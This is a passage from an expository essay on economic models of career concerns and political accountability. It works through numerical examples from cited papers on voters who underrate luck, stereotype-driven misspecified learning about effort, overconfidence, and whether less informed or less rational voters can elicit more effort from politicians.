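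But the cancellation requires voters to compare the incumbent with an average challenger and to care only about ability. Glaeser and Ponzetto consider voters who are also swayed by how likeable a candidate seems. These voters weigh results against likeability, and they give results more weight when they underrate luck. The mistake then improves both the politician's behaviour and the voters' choices, even with a single service.

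The effect of the bias also depends on the standard for promotion. Suppose that provincial superiors promote any mayor whose estimated ability is at least 1 point above average. With the variances from the table, correct superiors would require growth 4 points above expectations, which few mayors could reach. Superiors who believe the variances are 2 and 2 would require only 2 points, and an extra unit of effort would improve a mayor's chances more than four times as much. But if the province fills a fixed number of posts with the highest-rated mayors, the bias again has no effect, because it doesn't change their ranking.

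### Several tasks, and the cost to selection

Voters usually judge a government on several things at once, and luck affects some of them more than others. Glaeser and Ponzetto's example is an American president, who they think has much more control over foreign affairs than over the economy. Suppose that luck accounts for 80 percent of the variation in economic results and 20 percent of the variation in foreign affairs, which are invented numbers. Suppose also that voters care equally about the two, that both respond equally to spending, and that results vary as much in one as in the other.

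The best policy would be to divide the spending equally. But voters who understand luck perfectly give the economy a weight of 0.2 and foreign affairs 0.8, because they can learn more about the president from success abroad. He responds by putting only 20 percent of his public spending into the economy. These voters therefore encourage him to show off his talent where it is easiest to see and to underspend on the economy, which is equally important but where luck obscures his talent.

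Underrating luck reduces this distortion. Voters with a bias of one half think luck accounts for 40 percent of the variation in the economy and 10 percent in foreign affairs, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.9, and the economy's share of spending rises to 40 percent. If they ignored luck completely, that share would reach the ideal 50 percent. The president also keeps less of the budget for himself. His share falls from 39 to 36 percent as the bias rises from zero to one half, assuming that quadrupling the spending on a service doubles its output, that results typically vary by about a quarter, and that his discount factor is 0.9.

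The bias also makes voters worse at selecting presidents, because they give too much credit to those who were lucky with the economy. Formulas in Glaeser and Ponzetto's appendix allow a comparison of this loss with the benefit from better spending. Voters who judge luck correctly get 82 percent of the gain in ability that perfect selection would bring, and voters with a bias of one half get 78 percent. In this example, the improvement in spending is worth about fifty times as much to voters as the ability they lose. However, the example favours the bias because its two services differ only in how much luck affects them. If the service more affected by luck also responds weakly to money, or its results vary more, the president can end up keeping more of the budget. Glaeser and Ponzetto don't claim to know whether the gains outweigh the losses in real elections.

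They are more worried about what happens when biased voters choose institutions. Suppose a free press could reveal exactly how much luck had contributed to each result, and voters had to decide what that was worth. Biased voters think results are already a good guide to ability. If luck accounts for half of the variation in a single service and voters think it accounts for a quarter, they value the improvement in selection at only 56 percent of its true worth. In the model, the exception is when results are almost entirely luck. Politicians then hardly differ, so there is little to find out, and biased voters may overvalue the information.

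Glaeser and Ponzetto suggest this might explain why Turks and Russians protested so little when their governments took control of the press. But Glaeser and Ponzetto don't measure how strongly people in those countries underrate luck, and fear of arrest could also have kept people quiet.

### Opportunists who pass for honest politicians

Voters can also misread motives. In Glaeser and Ponzetto's second model, voters see how able an incumbent is and whether he has stolen from the budget, but not why he behaved as he did. Honest politicians never steal, corrupt ones always do, and opportunists steal when it benefits them. Some opportunists stay clean in their first term to win a second and, by law, final one. The model treats the fundamental attribution error as underestimating how many politicians are opportunists. Voters who make this error see good behaviour as a sign of good character when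 it may only be a response to the coming election.

Suppose that 90 percent of politicians are opportunists, 5 percent are honest and 5 percent are corrupt, but voters think only 45 percent are opportunists and divide the rest equally between the other two types. With one set of values that Glaeser and Ponzetto use for greed, ability and the rewards of office, their formula implies that 14 percent of opportunists would stay clean in their first term if voters knew the true shares, compared with 33 percent under the voters' mistaken beliefs. The mistaken voters place more trust in a clean record, so opportunists gain more by pretending to be honest.

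Voters still choose only whether to keep or replace the incumbent, but here the bias doesn't cancel out. They have to weigh his apparent honesty against his ability, and their mistake gives a clean record more weight, much as underrating luck gives results more weight relative to charm.

Voters who mistake opportunists for honest politicians find a clean record more convincing. So do voters who mistake opportunists for corrupt politicians, because fewer of the people with clean records then seem to be pretending. But if voters become so cynical that the share of politicians they believe are honest shrinks proportionally more than the share they believe are opportunists, good behaviour earns less trust and opportunists steal more. If voters think nobody is honest, an opportunist gains nothing from a clean record.

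In most of Glaeser and Ponzetto's simulations, voters are better off with the bias than without it. In the exception, politicians value office so highly that a moderate level of bias is enough to keep every opportunist clean in his first term. More bias can't improve their behaviour and only leads voters to re-elect the wrong people.

Even where the bias improves politicians' behaviour, it leads voters to overestimate the honesty of those with clean records. In the example, voters think a politician with a clean first term has a 65 percent chance of being honest, when the true chance is 15 percent. The better behaviour makes this error worse, because more of the clean records now belong to opportunists.

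In ordinary elections the damage is limited, because an opportunist who wins a second term can steal for only one term. Glaeser and Ponzetto then add a rare constitutional crisis in which voters can make a first-term incumbent ruler for life. An opportunist with no more elections to win would start stealing at once, but biased voters expect most politicians with clean records to stay clean. With the numbers above, biased voters would give permanent power to 54 percent of incumbents with clean records, while voters who knew the true shares would give it to 36 percent. Biased voters would also be slightly too reluctant to give permanent power to very able politicians who had openly stolen, because they overestimate their chance of finding an honest replacement.

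The result is not fully general, because voters who overestimate how honest politicians are also overrate the challengers. In some cases, this makes them too reluctant to keep even a clean incumbent for life. This complication doesn't arise in the simplest case, where every politician is an opportunist but voters think some are honest. Those voters may vote for a dictatorship that no informed voter would want.

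Voters who make the same mistake have little reason to reform the system that politicians work in. People who believe that character explains corruption will replace a corrupt government and expect the next one to be better, although it will face the same temptations. Glaeser and Ponzetto think this describes many corrupt democracies, and they recommend constitutions that change only slowly and after long debate. Their evidence for these political effects is mostly anecdotal, and they concede that the strength of the bias across a population is "unknown and possibly unknowable". They rely more on studies showing that voters reward governors for luck, such as a rise in the oil price.

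## What happens when the evaluator is wrong about ability and keeps learning?

Employers can understand luck perfectly and still be wrong about a manager's average ability. In Holmström's model, that mistake would change his pay but not his effort. Employers who underrated him would start from too low an estimate, but an extra unit of output would raise it by as much as if they had rated him correctly, because the updating weight depends only on the variances. However, his results would keep beating their expectations, and employers who refused to revise their view of his ability would need another explanation, which can affect how hard he works.

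Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, study evaluators who are wrong about ability and attribute unexpected results to effort. In their leading example, two students, Alice and Bob, are equally capable, but their school and future employers believe that girls have less raw talent. When Alice does better than they expected, they keep the stereotype and conclude that studying must be unusually productive for her. The school then changes how closely it assesses her, which changes her effort and therefore the results everyone learns from.

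### The best explanation an evaluator will accept

Echenique and Li use Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), to work out where such a process ends. Each party acts optimally given its beliefs, and it settles on the beliefs that best fit the data among those it considers possible. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, by contrast, beliefs about the consequences of each action must be correct.

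Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate best fit with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but an observer is certain that its chance of heads is 25, 30, 60 or 90 percent. The misfit of each possibility is the average, over many flips, of

log(true probability of what happened / believed probability of what happened).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0.020 for 60 percent and 0.087 for 30 percent, so the observer grows more and more certain of 60 percent. If he considered only 25 and 75 percent possible, the two would fit equally badly, and he would swing forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

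Unlike the observer of the coin, an evaluator can affect the data through her decisions. Esponda and Pouzo's original paper describes an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. Both performances are pure luck, so students who did badly tend to improve whatever she tells them, but she doesn't allow for this. If she criticises everyone below average and praises everyone above it, the students she criticised improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and those she praised decline by as much. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so she begins to criticise some good performances too. The less she minds being unfair, the more students she criticises, and the results still seem to confirm her belief.

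### How underrated ability becomes overrated effort

In Echenique and Li's model, effort has a productivity, β, and

result = ability + β × effort + noise.

The school chooses an assessment intensity h between 0 and 1. Closer assessment removes noise, and Echenique and Li scale h so that it is also the updating weight. Employers see the result and reward the student for the ability they infer from it. The student knows her own β. The school and employers, whom Echenique and Li together call society, have to learn β, but they are certain of a wrong value for her average ability.

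Suppose effort a costs the student a²/2. An extra unit of effort raises her result by β and her reward by hβ, so she chooses a = hβ, and her effort adds hβ² to her average result. Society understands this rule. It therefore looks for a value of β that makes the average result it expects equal to the one it sees:

believed β² = true β² + (true ability − believed ability) / h.

Suppose the true β is 1 and society underrates Alice's ability by 0.5. At h = 0.5, her effort really adds 0.5 to her result, but society also credits effort with the 0.5 that comes from her underrated ability. It concludes that β² is 2, so β is 1.41. At h = 1, Alice works twice as hard, so the misattributed 0.5 is smaller relative to what her effort adds, and society concludes that β is 1.22.

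Society also misjudges how hard she works. At h = 0.5 her effort is 0.5, but society thinks it is 0.71, which is what someone with a β of 1.41 would choose. Watching her study would make society's belief about β worse, because society now attributes some of the surprise to effort it overestimates. If it knew her effort was 0.5, it would have to attribute all of the surprise to productivity and would believe that β was 2. Echenique and Li prove that observing effort generally worsens the belief about β when the error about ability is small, at least for the equilibrium closest to the truth.

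### Why overrating can feed on itself

The school values what effort produces, but assessment uses resources. If the school expects effort to add hβ² in value and assessment uses up h², its best choice is h = β²/2, where β is the value the school believes is correct. A school with correct beliefs would choose 0.5.

Now suppose that society underrates Alice by only 0.1, and that each belief lasts long enough for average results to become clear. From her early results, the school estimates β² at 1.2 and raises the assessment intensity, h, to 0.6. She then works harder, so the unexplained 0.1 matters less and the school's error shrinks. Its estimate of β² settles at 1.17, with a believed β of 1.08 and h at 0.59.

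Society overrates Bob's ability by 0.1, so his results fall short of what it expects, and it concludes that studying helps him less than it had thought. Its estimate of β² falls to 0.8, and the school cuts h to 0.4. Bob now gains less from a good result, so he works less, which makes society's error larger. It must explain the same shortfall with a smaller contribution from effort, so its estimate of β² falls again, to 0.75. Each later drop is smaller, and the believed β settles at 0.85.

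If society overrated Bob by 0.2, the steps would not shrink. Its estimate of β² would go from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.33, and then to the lowest value it allowed. If society overrated him by 0.5, its estimate would fall to that lowest value in one step, even if the school kept h at 0.5, because his effort adds only 0.5 and society would have to believe that it added nothing.

An error of 0.1 can end just as badly if society is pessimistic about Bob's effort from the beginning. If society's believed β starts above 0.53, it recovers to 0.85, but if it starts below 0.53, it falls to 0.2, the lowest value the table assumes society considers. A belief of exactly 0.53 would stay there only if nothing disturbed it. Because the true β is 1, actual effort equals assessment intensity.

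| Society's view of ability | Believed β | Assessment and actual effort | Effort society believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrated by 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overrated by 0.1, starting optimistic | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Overrated by 0.1, starting pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Echenique and Li's Theorem 1 shows that this pattern doesn't depend on these particular formulas. It assumes that people work harder when their effort is more productive or they are assessed more closely, that closer assessment raises output more when people are more productive, and that schools assess people more closely when they think effort is productive. Underrating ability then leads to a single stable equilibrium in which society overrates the productivity of effort. Overrating ability leads to an odd number of equilibria, alternately stable and unstable, and society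 underrates productivity in all of them. Even if the overrating is slight, the collapse is one of the stable outcomes as long as society considers a low enough productivity possible.

In every equilibrium except possibly the lowest, society predicts average results correctly, so it has no reason to reconsider based on the average. After the collapse in the table, Bob's results still fall about 0.08 short of what society expects, but no explanation that society considers possible would fit better. Echenique and Li also study how society's beliefs change as results arrive one at a time. With a further restriction on how effort affects results, they prove that beliefs almost surely end up at a stable equilibrium and have some chance of ending up at each one.

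By their Theorem 2, beliefs about productivity move further from the truth when society's error about ability grows or when the school has less reason to assess closely, for example because assessment becomes more expensive. If assessment became a quarter cheaper in the example, the believed β would fall from 1.08 to 1.06 for Alice and rise from 0.85 to 0.90 for Bob. Bob would also be safer from collapse, since the point below which beliefs spiral downward would fall from 0.53 to 0.43.

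### Girls at school, women at work

If employers pay only for ability, Alice earns 0.2 less than Bob on average while working over 60 percent harder. But employers may also value what they think effort produces. If they pay for half of that, and both true abilities are set to zero, Alice's average pay is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.23. She earns slightly more but is worse off, because effort lowers her welfare by 0.17 and his by 0.07. Echenique and Li therefore warn against treating a closing pay gap as proof that a stereotype has disappeared. Employers may have kept the stereotype and added an exaggerated belief in women's diligence.

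The effect on effort depends on who holds the mistaken belief. If only employers underrated Alice, and the school had correct beliefs and cared only about what effort produced, the school would assess her at 0.5 and she would work as hard as any other student, although the employers' mistake would still affect her pay.

As evidence, Echenique and Li cite studies in which teachers gave girls' mathematics work more detailed and critical feedback than boys', flagging small errors that they often overlooked in boys' work. They also cite findings that women in economics wait longer for their papers to pass peer review, put more work into their writing, and get more probing questions when they present at seminars. Letters of recommendation for junior academic jobs more often describe women as hardworking or diligent. Echenique and Li see a similar pattern in the stereotype of Asian students as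 industrious but uncreative, and in the pressure on them to work exceptionally hard.

These findings fit the prediction that underrated people face more scrutiny and work harder, but most of them don't show why. In the model, the school looks closely at Alice because it thinks her effort is especially productive. A simpler possibility is that evaluators doubt women's ability and demand more proof. In one study that Echenique and Li cite, a professor assessing a fictitious female candidate wanted proof that she had won her grants and produced her papers without help, which suggests doubt about her ability rather than special faith in her effort. The letters of recommendation bear more directly on the model's explanation because they show what evaluators believe about effort.

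Echenique and Li draw on Theorem 2 to recommend measures that make assessment cheaper or give schools more reason to want effort, such as paying teachers for students' performance. They argue that allowing many retakes of a standardised test can have the opposite effect, because it makes studying relatively more costly for poorer students. They also compare two rules for treating groups equally. A school can ignore a student's group, or it can know the group but assess everyone with the same intensity.

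Suppose society overrates half the students by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.1. If the school could assess each half differently, its belief about the overrated half would collapse. If it must assess both equally, its high opinion of the underrated half's effort keeps assessment higher for everyone. Assessment settles at 0.44, and the school's belief about the overrated half's β settles at 0.74. A school that ignored group membership would see only that its students did slightly worse than expected on average, and its opinion of everyone's effort could collapse if it started out pessimistic enough.

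Echenique and Li also apply the model to politics, with Congress as the evaluator, the president as the agent and voters as the market. Partisans underrate the other side's politicians, attribute their successes to manipulation and scrutinise them more. Data on nearly 13,000 congressional investigations between 1898 and 2014 show more scrutiny when the president's opponents control Congress. But even a party that judged the president's ability perfectly accurately would have an electoral reason to investigate him.

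### People who are wrong about themselves

A person can make a similar mistake about his own ability. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study someone who is certain that he is abler than he really is and learns about the conditions he works in. In their effort example, output before the cost of effort is

(ability + effort) × return,

plus noise, and he doesn't know the return. Suppose that effort costs effort²/2 and the true return is 1, so the best effort is also 1. His ability is 0.5, but he believes it is 1.

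At an effort of 1, he produces 1.5 on average instead of the 2 he expected, and he concludes that the return is only 0.75. He cuts his effort to 0.75. His output falls by more than he expected, to 1.25, so he lowers his estimate again, to 0.71, where it roughly settles. Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning, because he ends up with a less accurate belief than if he had been unable to change his effort.

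If he believed his ability was 0.25, he would be pleasantly surprised, estimate the return at 1.2 and work too hard. But the extra effort would produce less than he expected, and his estimate would fall to 1.18. In a related version of the model, Heidhues and colleagues prove that an underconfident person's loss never exceeds his error about his ability, while an overconfident person's loss can be many times his error.

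Overrating ability therefore reduces effort in both models, but for different reasons. Bob knows exactly what studying does for him and works less because the school has weakened his incentive. The overconfident worker has the same incentive as before but no longer believes that effort is worthwhile. Ba and Gindin (2023) found in *A multi-agent model of misspecified learning with overconfidence* that when two overconfident people worked on a joint project, one person's response could deepen the other's pessimism.

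Confidence can also increase effort. Heidhues and colleagues' result requires that ability and effort add to output separately, or reinforce each other only weakly. If effort raises output much more for able people, someone who overrates his ability has a reason to work harder. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) models a team whose members' skills complement each other. They all overestimate their influence on the project and work harder than they would in the lowest-effort equilibrium with correct beliefs.

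The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information sometimes made their beliefs worse, as Heidhues and colleagues predicted. But *Looking at the Bright Side* (2018) reports that correcting people's inflated beliefs about their productivity made them work less. Both results could hold, since overconfidence could motivate people at first and discourage them after repeated disappointments.

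A wrong model need not distort effort. Esponda and Pouzo consider a taxpayer who doesn't realise that his tax rate rises with his income. If the tax is 0.2 × income², income equals effort plus luck, and effort costs effort²/2, his best effort is 0.71. If he mistakes his average tax rate for the rate on his next dollar, he works too hard, at 0.83. If he instead fits a straight line to his tax bills, his model is still wrong, but the line has the right slope at his income, so he chooses 0.71.

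### How long could the mistake last?

Echenique and Li's results depend on society never revising its belief about average ability, no matter how many results it sees. They defend this assumption by noting that stereotypes are stubborn. But the data in their model could expose the error if the school varied its assessment. Suppose society underrates Alice by 0.5 and assesses her at h = 0.5. Society believes that β² is 2, so it expects her average result to rise by 1 when h goes from 0.5 to 1. It actually rises by 0.5. An evaluator willing to question its beliefs about both β and ability could work out from the two averages that β is 1 and that Alice is abler than it thought. Society in the model revises only its estimate of β, lowering it to 1.22.

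Heidhues and colleagues make a similar point about overconfidence. Once a person's effort has settled, his results vary around his prediction exactly as he expects from luck, so even unlimited data would give him no reason to suspect that he is overconfident. If he had to keep switching between two levels of effort, his predictions would be wrong for at least one of them. In their 2026 review, Esponda and Pouzo say that researchers are only beginning to address which wrong models survive and why.

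Echenique and Li also draw ability anew each period and have agents care only about the current reward. This suits a school that judges one cohort after another by the same stereotype, but it leaves out the long career in which a manager builds a reputation. And they assume that closer assessment always makes people work harder. Heidhues and colleagues cite management research by Manzoni and Barsoux on the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager whose subordinate disappoints him tightens control and assigns duller work, which reduces the subordinate's motivation and lowers his performance further. Such a manager would respond to Bob's poor results by watching him more closely, but Bob might still work less.

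## Can a less informed or less rational evaluator get more effort?

An evaluator can sometimes get more effort by learning less about the agent, or by following a rule that makes no sense once the results are in. This is because agents choose their effort in advance, based on how they expect the evaluator to respond. In Echenique and Li's model, by contrast, a school makes a student work harder by assessing her more closely.

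### Grades and pass marks

Dewatripont and colleagues give an example of a student who studies only if employers can't see her exact grade. The grade is her ability plus her effort, with no luck involved. Her ability is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and she doesn't know which. Studying adds 1 to her grade, and she dislikes it as much as losing, say, 0.5 in pay. Employers then pay her what they think her ability is.

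If employers see the grade and expect her not to study, they can infer her ability exactly from a grade of 0, 1 or 5. Studying would help only if her ability were 0, because she would then get a 1 and look like a student with an ability of 1. A grade of 2 or 6 would just show that she had studied. She has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1, so her average gain is a third, which is less than the cost of 0.5. If employers expect her to study, she still won't, because she would lose only a third on average by not studying.

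Now suppose the university reports only whether her grade was at least 1. Employers who expect her not to study would infer an average ability of 3 from a pass, halfway between 1 and 5, and an ability of 0 from a fail. Studying guarantees a pass and raises her expected pay from 2 to 3, so she studies. Employers soon expect this, and a pass is then worth only 2, the average ability of all students. She keeps studying because otherwise she would have a one-in-three chance of failing and earning nothing.

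Everyone now passes, so employers learn nothing about ability, which they could have inferred perfectly from the full grades. The university gets effort this way, but employers can no longer use the results to select for ability.

The example relies on an unusual spread of ability. A pass is attractive because it groups a barely adequate student with a far better one, and there is nobody in between. Dewatripont and colleagues show that full grades produce more effort than pass/fail if ability, effort and luck add together and the distributions of ability and luck are log-concave. Roughly, this means each distribution has a single peak and extreme values quickly become rare. The bell curve is log-concave, so Holmström's managers would work less under pass/fail.

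Firms often withhold some results from their workers. Hansen (2010) studied managers who decide how much to disclose in a performance review when workers have career concerns. Disclosure exposes workers to uncertainty about how hard they will work later, but it also lets them use their effort now to influence what the employer expects of them later. The employer and worker together gain the most when the manager discloses middling results and hides very good and very bad ones.

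### Which information weakens the incentive?

Dewatripont and colleagues also give a rule for how effort changes when an evaluator who already sees the result gets a second measure. Effort rises if, for a given result, a higher value of that measure suggests greater ability and harder work tends to raise it. Effort also rises if both of these directions are reversed, but falls if only one is.

This covers the two cases in Liang's exercises, where evidence of ability weakened the incentive and evidence of luck strengthened it. Suppose two mayors' cities both grew by 8 percent, but one mayor worked harder. He probably had less ability, and so a lower score on an aptitude test. A high score is good news about ability, but more effort for the same growth goes with a lower score, so the directions differ and the test reduces effort. The harder-working mayor also probably had less luck. Evidence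 of a lucky boom is bad news about ability, and more effort for the same growth goes with less luck, so the directions match and this evidence increases effort.

In another example from Dewatripont and colleagues, information reduces effort because hard work makes the worker look less talented. A worker operates a machine and enjoys the work up to a point. If the employer observes nothing, the worker works up to that point. If the employer sees only the machine's condition, and takes good condition as a sign of a talented operator, the worker uses the machine less and so does less useful work.

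### Voters who can see effort

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, show that voters can get less effort when they can see it. One would expect them to get more, since hidden effort is the source of moral hazard.

In a simple version of their model, an incumbent serves a first term and then faces a challenger. Each politician's ability is 2 or 0 with equal chances, and nobody knows which. The result is the sum of ability, effort and luck, where luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Voters who see only the result subtract the effort they expect and keep the incumbent if at least 1 remains, the midpoint between the two abilities. If he works a little harder than they expect, his chance of re-election rises by about 0.24 per unit of effort. If he values office at 1 and effort reduces his payoff by effort²/2, he chooses an effort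 of 0.24.

Voters who see an incumbent's effort subtract his actual effort from the result. Working harder therefore doesn't change his chance of re-election, so he makes no effort.

Seeing his effort doesn't help these voters choose a better politician either. Voters who can't see it can still work out what he will choose, so both groups subtract the right amount for effort. The less informed voters get the effort and still end up with an able politician in the second term 67 percent of the time, the same rate as voters who see his effort.

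Voters can't pay an incumbent for the effort they see, and by election day that effort is in the past. They can only affect who governs next, and in this example the effort doesn't help them choose.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita prove that voters always get more effort when they can't see it. Not seeing effort also leaves voters better off overall if effort and ability add together or reinforce each other. In the reinforcing case, voters who see effort may still get some. For example, if effort multiplies ability, harder work makes the difference between more and less able politicians easier to see, and an incumbent who is probably able welcomes that.

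The case against informed voters is weaker when politicians differ in their views rather than their ability. In the paper's main model, voters want a policy of 0. Half of all politicians are moderates, who always choose 0. An extremist incumbent prefers, say, 1, and an extremist challenger from the other party prefers −1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal.

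If voters can see the policy, anything other than 0 exposes the incumbent as an extremist, so he chooses either 0 or his own preferred policy. If voters notice only how well off they are, which also depends on luck, a small compromise slightly improves his chances of reelection, so he always compromises somewhat. The table shows the policy he chooses and the voters' average loss over both terms, with both sides giving the second term the same weight.

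| Weight on the second term | Extremist's policy if voters see it | Policy if they don't | Voters' loss if they see it | Loss if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When the second term matters little, the informed voters identify every extremist but get no compromise from them. When it matters more, extremists compromise fully, and the informed voters can't tell them from moderates, so they re-elect both. Which group of voters does better depends on how much politicians and voters care about the future.

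### Why the rational rule is not the best rule

A rational voter keeps the incumbent if he seems better than the challenger. James Fearon pointed out that this holds even if past results are only slightly informative about the future, because no one can change the past. But a rule chosen after the results are in need not be the one that would have motivated the incumbent best. Voters would often like to promise a different rule in advance, but they can't do so credibly.

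In the effort example, suppose that 80 percent of politicians have an ability of 2. The rational bar is still 1 after voters subtract the effort they expect. The table shows what would happen if voters used a stricter bar and the incumbent knew it. The last column gives the total change in results over both terms.

| Bar, after subtracting expected effort | Effort | Chance of an able politician next term | Voters' gain over the rational bar |
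|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rational) | 0.24 | 90.9% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 90.8% | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 90.0% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 87.6% | 0.02 |
| 2.5 | 0.29 | 84.8% | −0.08 |

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita identify three effects of a slightly stricter rule. First, voters make worse choices, because they vote out some incumbents who are probably better than the challenger. Second, the incumbent changes his effort, which changes results in the first term. Third, the change in effort can change how much results reveal about ability. The third effect does not occur in this example because effort and ability add together.

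The first effect is tiny when the bar moves only slightly. An incumbent who lands exactly on the rational bar is no better or worse than the challenger, so voters lose nothing by dismissing him and very little by dismissing someone just above it. Raising the bar from 1 to 1.2 lowers the chance of an able successor by only 0.15 percentage points, while effort rises by 12 percent. Whether voters gain therefore depends on the change in effort. If a slightly stricter rule would hurt voters, a slightly more lenient one would help them. It would take a coincidence for neither to help, so Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita prove that some departure from rational voting almost always improves voters' welfare.

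In the example, a stricter bar gets more effort because most incumbents are able and would usually clear the rational bar without trying. Raising the bar to their typical results makes effort more likely to decide the election. If 80 percent of politicians had an ability of 0, most would usually miss the rational bar, and a more lenient one would motivate them better. If exactly half were able, a slight change in either direction would have almost no effect on effort, which is one of the coincidences the proof must exclude.

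The result shows only that some irrational rule beats the rational one, and most irrational rules may still be worse. If the voters in the example were too lenient, they would get less effort and make worse choices. The result also requires the incumbent to know how voters will behave, because a strict rule can't increase his effort if he doesn't expect it.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita criticize a long debate in political science in which voters' ignorance counts as evidence against democracy and their competence as evidence for it. In these models, better information and reasoning would never hurt voters if politicians behaved the same way whatever voters did. But politicians do respond to voters, so evidence about voters can't settle how well a democracy works unless someone also studies what politicians do. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita say they are not arguing that voters would be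 better or worse off if they knew less or reasoned less well than they do now.

### When effort hides ability

In the additive model, extra effort leaves the gap between able and less able politicians unchanged. In *Accountability and Information in Elections*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) examine what happens when extra effort changes that gap. They call effort and ability complements if effort helps able politicians more, which widens the gap, and substitutes if it helps less able politicians more, which narrows it.

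Effort and ability can be complements in one part of a job and substitutes in another. Suppose an able politician is one whom civil servants like working for. Effort spent designing an ambitious reform achieves more for the able politician, because officials will carry the reform out properly, so effort and ability are complements. They are substitutes when the effort goes into checking that officials do their work, because checking achieves more for the less able politician, whose officials would otherwise neglect that work.

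Ashworth and colleagues prove that when effort and ability are complements, more effort makes results more informative about ability, so anything that makes politicians work harder also helps voters choose between them. When effort and ability are substitutes, more effort makes results less informative, so voters may have to choose between getting more effort and selecting abler politicians.

One of their examples has three levels of effort. Each result is the average for that level of effort, shown below, plus luck with a standard deviation of 1.

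| Effort | Less able politician | Able politician |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 |
| Medium | 35 | 37 |
| High | 38 | 39 |

Sixty percent of politicians are able. Moving from medium to high effort raises the average first-term result from 36.2 to 38.6. But it also shrinks the gap between able and less able politicians' results from 2 to 1. Because of luck, the smaller gap makes it harder to tell them apart, and the chance of having an able politician in the second term falls from 76 to 69 percent. Nobody makes an effort in that last term, so an able politician's result is 36 higher than a less able one's. Voters therefore gain 2.4 in the first term and lose about 2.6 in the second.

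The example makes selection unusually valuable, because a less able politician who doesn't work produces nothing. Ashworth and colleagues also show that more effort is always better for voters if nearly all politicians are able, or nearly all are not, since voters then gain little from choosing between them. Still, the example refutes the common assumption that reforms that make politicians work harder must be good for voters. Rodina, in work on how much information about an agent to reveal, likewise finds that a key condition is how effort changes what results reveal about ability.

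The same effect makes it hard to judge voters by how demanding they seem, because voters who expect more effort may accept a lower result. In another example, results are effort times ability plus luck, and both effort and ability can be 1 or 2. Only 10 percent of incumbents have an ability of 2, compared with 80 percent of challengers, so an incumbent needs a remarkable result to be re-elected. He needs about 5.1 if voters expect an effort of 1, but only 4.8 if they expect 2. Results depend more on ability when effort is higher, so a lower one is convincing enough. An observer who saw the required result fall might conclude that voters had become complacent, although politicians were working twice as hard.

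### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Voters' expectations can also determine how hard politicians work. In the example with three levels of effort, suppose office is worth 10, medium effort costs 0.5 and high effort costs 5.

If voters expect high effort, they require a result of 38.5. High effort then gives a politician a 54 percent chance of re-election, and medium effort gives him 4 percent. The 50-point increase is worth 5 to him, more than the 4.5 he gives up by making the extra effort. If voters expect medium effort, they require a result of 36. Medium effort then gives him a 57 percent chance, and high effort gives him 99 percent. The increase is now worth only 4.2, so he doesn't make the extra effort. Voters' expectations are correct in both cases, and neither side has a reason to change.

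Gan and Li's example also had two stable outcomes, but ability mattered in it only when the worker tried. Ashworth and colleagues show that effort and ability don't have to reinforce each other in this way. Whatever the relation between them, some mix of able and less able politicians makes two stable levels of effort possible. If incumbents and challengers come from the same pool, at least half of it must be able when effort and ability add together. The required share is smaller when they are complements and larger when they are substitutes. These results allow any value of office and any cost of effort, so they show that two outcomes are possible but don't show that they are common.

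Ashworth and colleagues say that a society stuck in the worse of two such outcomes is in an accountability trap. Such traps might help explain why countries with similar institutions have governments of very different quality, and why voters in badly governed countries often don't punish poor performance. Cynical voters expect little, and politicians who know this have little reason to do more. A new electoral law might change nothing if expectations stayed the same. Ashworth and colleagues cite the political scientist Miriam Golden, who observed that improvements often come suddenly, "as part of a wave of public revulsion".

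A society can also get stuck with too much effort. In the example, voters would be slightly better off with medium effort, because they would learn more about whom to keep.

### Blaming politicians for bad luck, and excusing them for bad results

Some researchers have found that voters punish incumbents for natural disasters and football losses. This differs from underrating luck in general, because voters can see the event and should know that the politician didn't cause it. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita describe these voters as failing to filter. For the incumbent, this mistake works like extra noise in the election.

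Extra noise usually weakens the incentive, but it can strengthen it. In the effort example with equal shares of both types, suppose the events voters fail to filter vary as much as ordinary luck. Effort then falls from 0.24 to 0.22 if the gap in ability is 2, but rises from 0.05 to 0.10 if the gap is 4. With the wider gap, able incumbents are almost sure to win and less able ones almost sure to lose, so neither has much reason to try. The extra noise makes both outcomes less certain. In general, a little extra noise raises effort if the gap between the two types' results is more than twice the standard deviation of ordinary luck.

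More effort doesn't necessarily leave voters better off, because they also make worse choices. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's proof for the effort model counts the effect of greater effort but leaves out the direct loss from those choices. In the example with a gap of 4, the loss of ability in the second term is about 0.11, more than twice the gain in effort. Voters would gain overall if effort were only a third as burdensome to the politician, since effort would then rise by 0.15. The proof for the model of extremists includes the direct loss. In that model, voters can gain if extremists' views are far from voters' views, moderates are rare and the second term matters little.

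Voters may also believe what they want to believe about a politician. Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability*, separate two effects of this motivated reasoning: divergence, where voters with different preferences come to hold different beliefs, and desensitisation, where voters' beliefs respond less to the incumbent's performance. They find that motivated reasoning harms accountability, but generally because of desensitisation rather than divergence.

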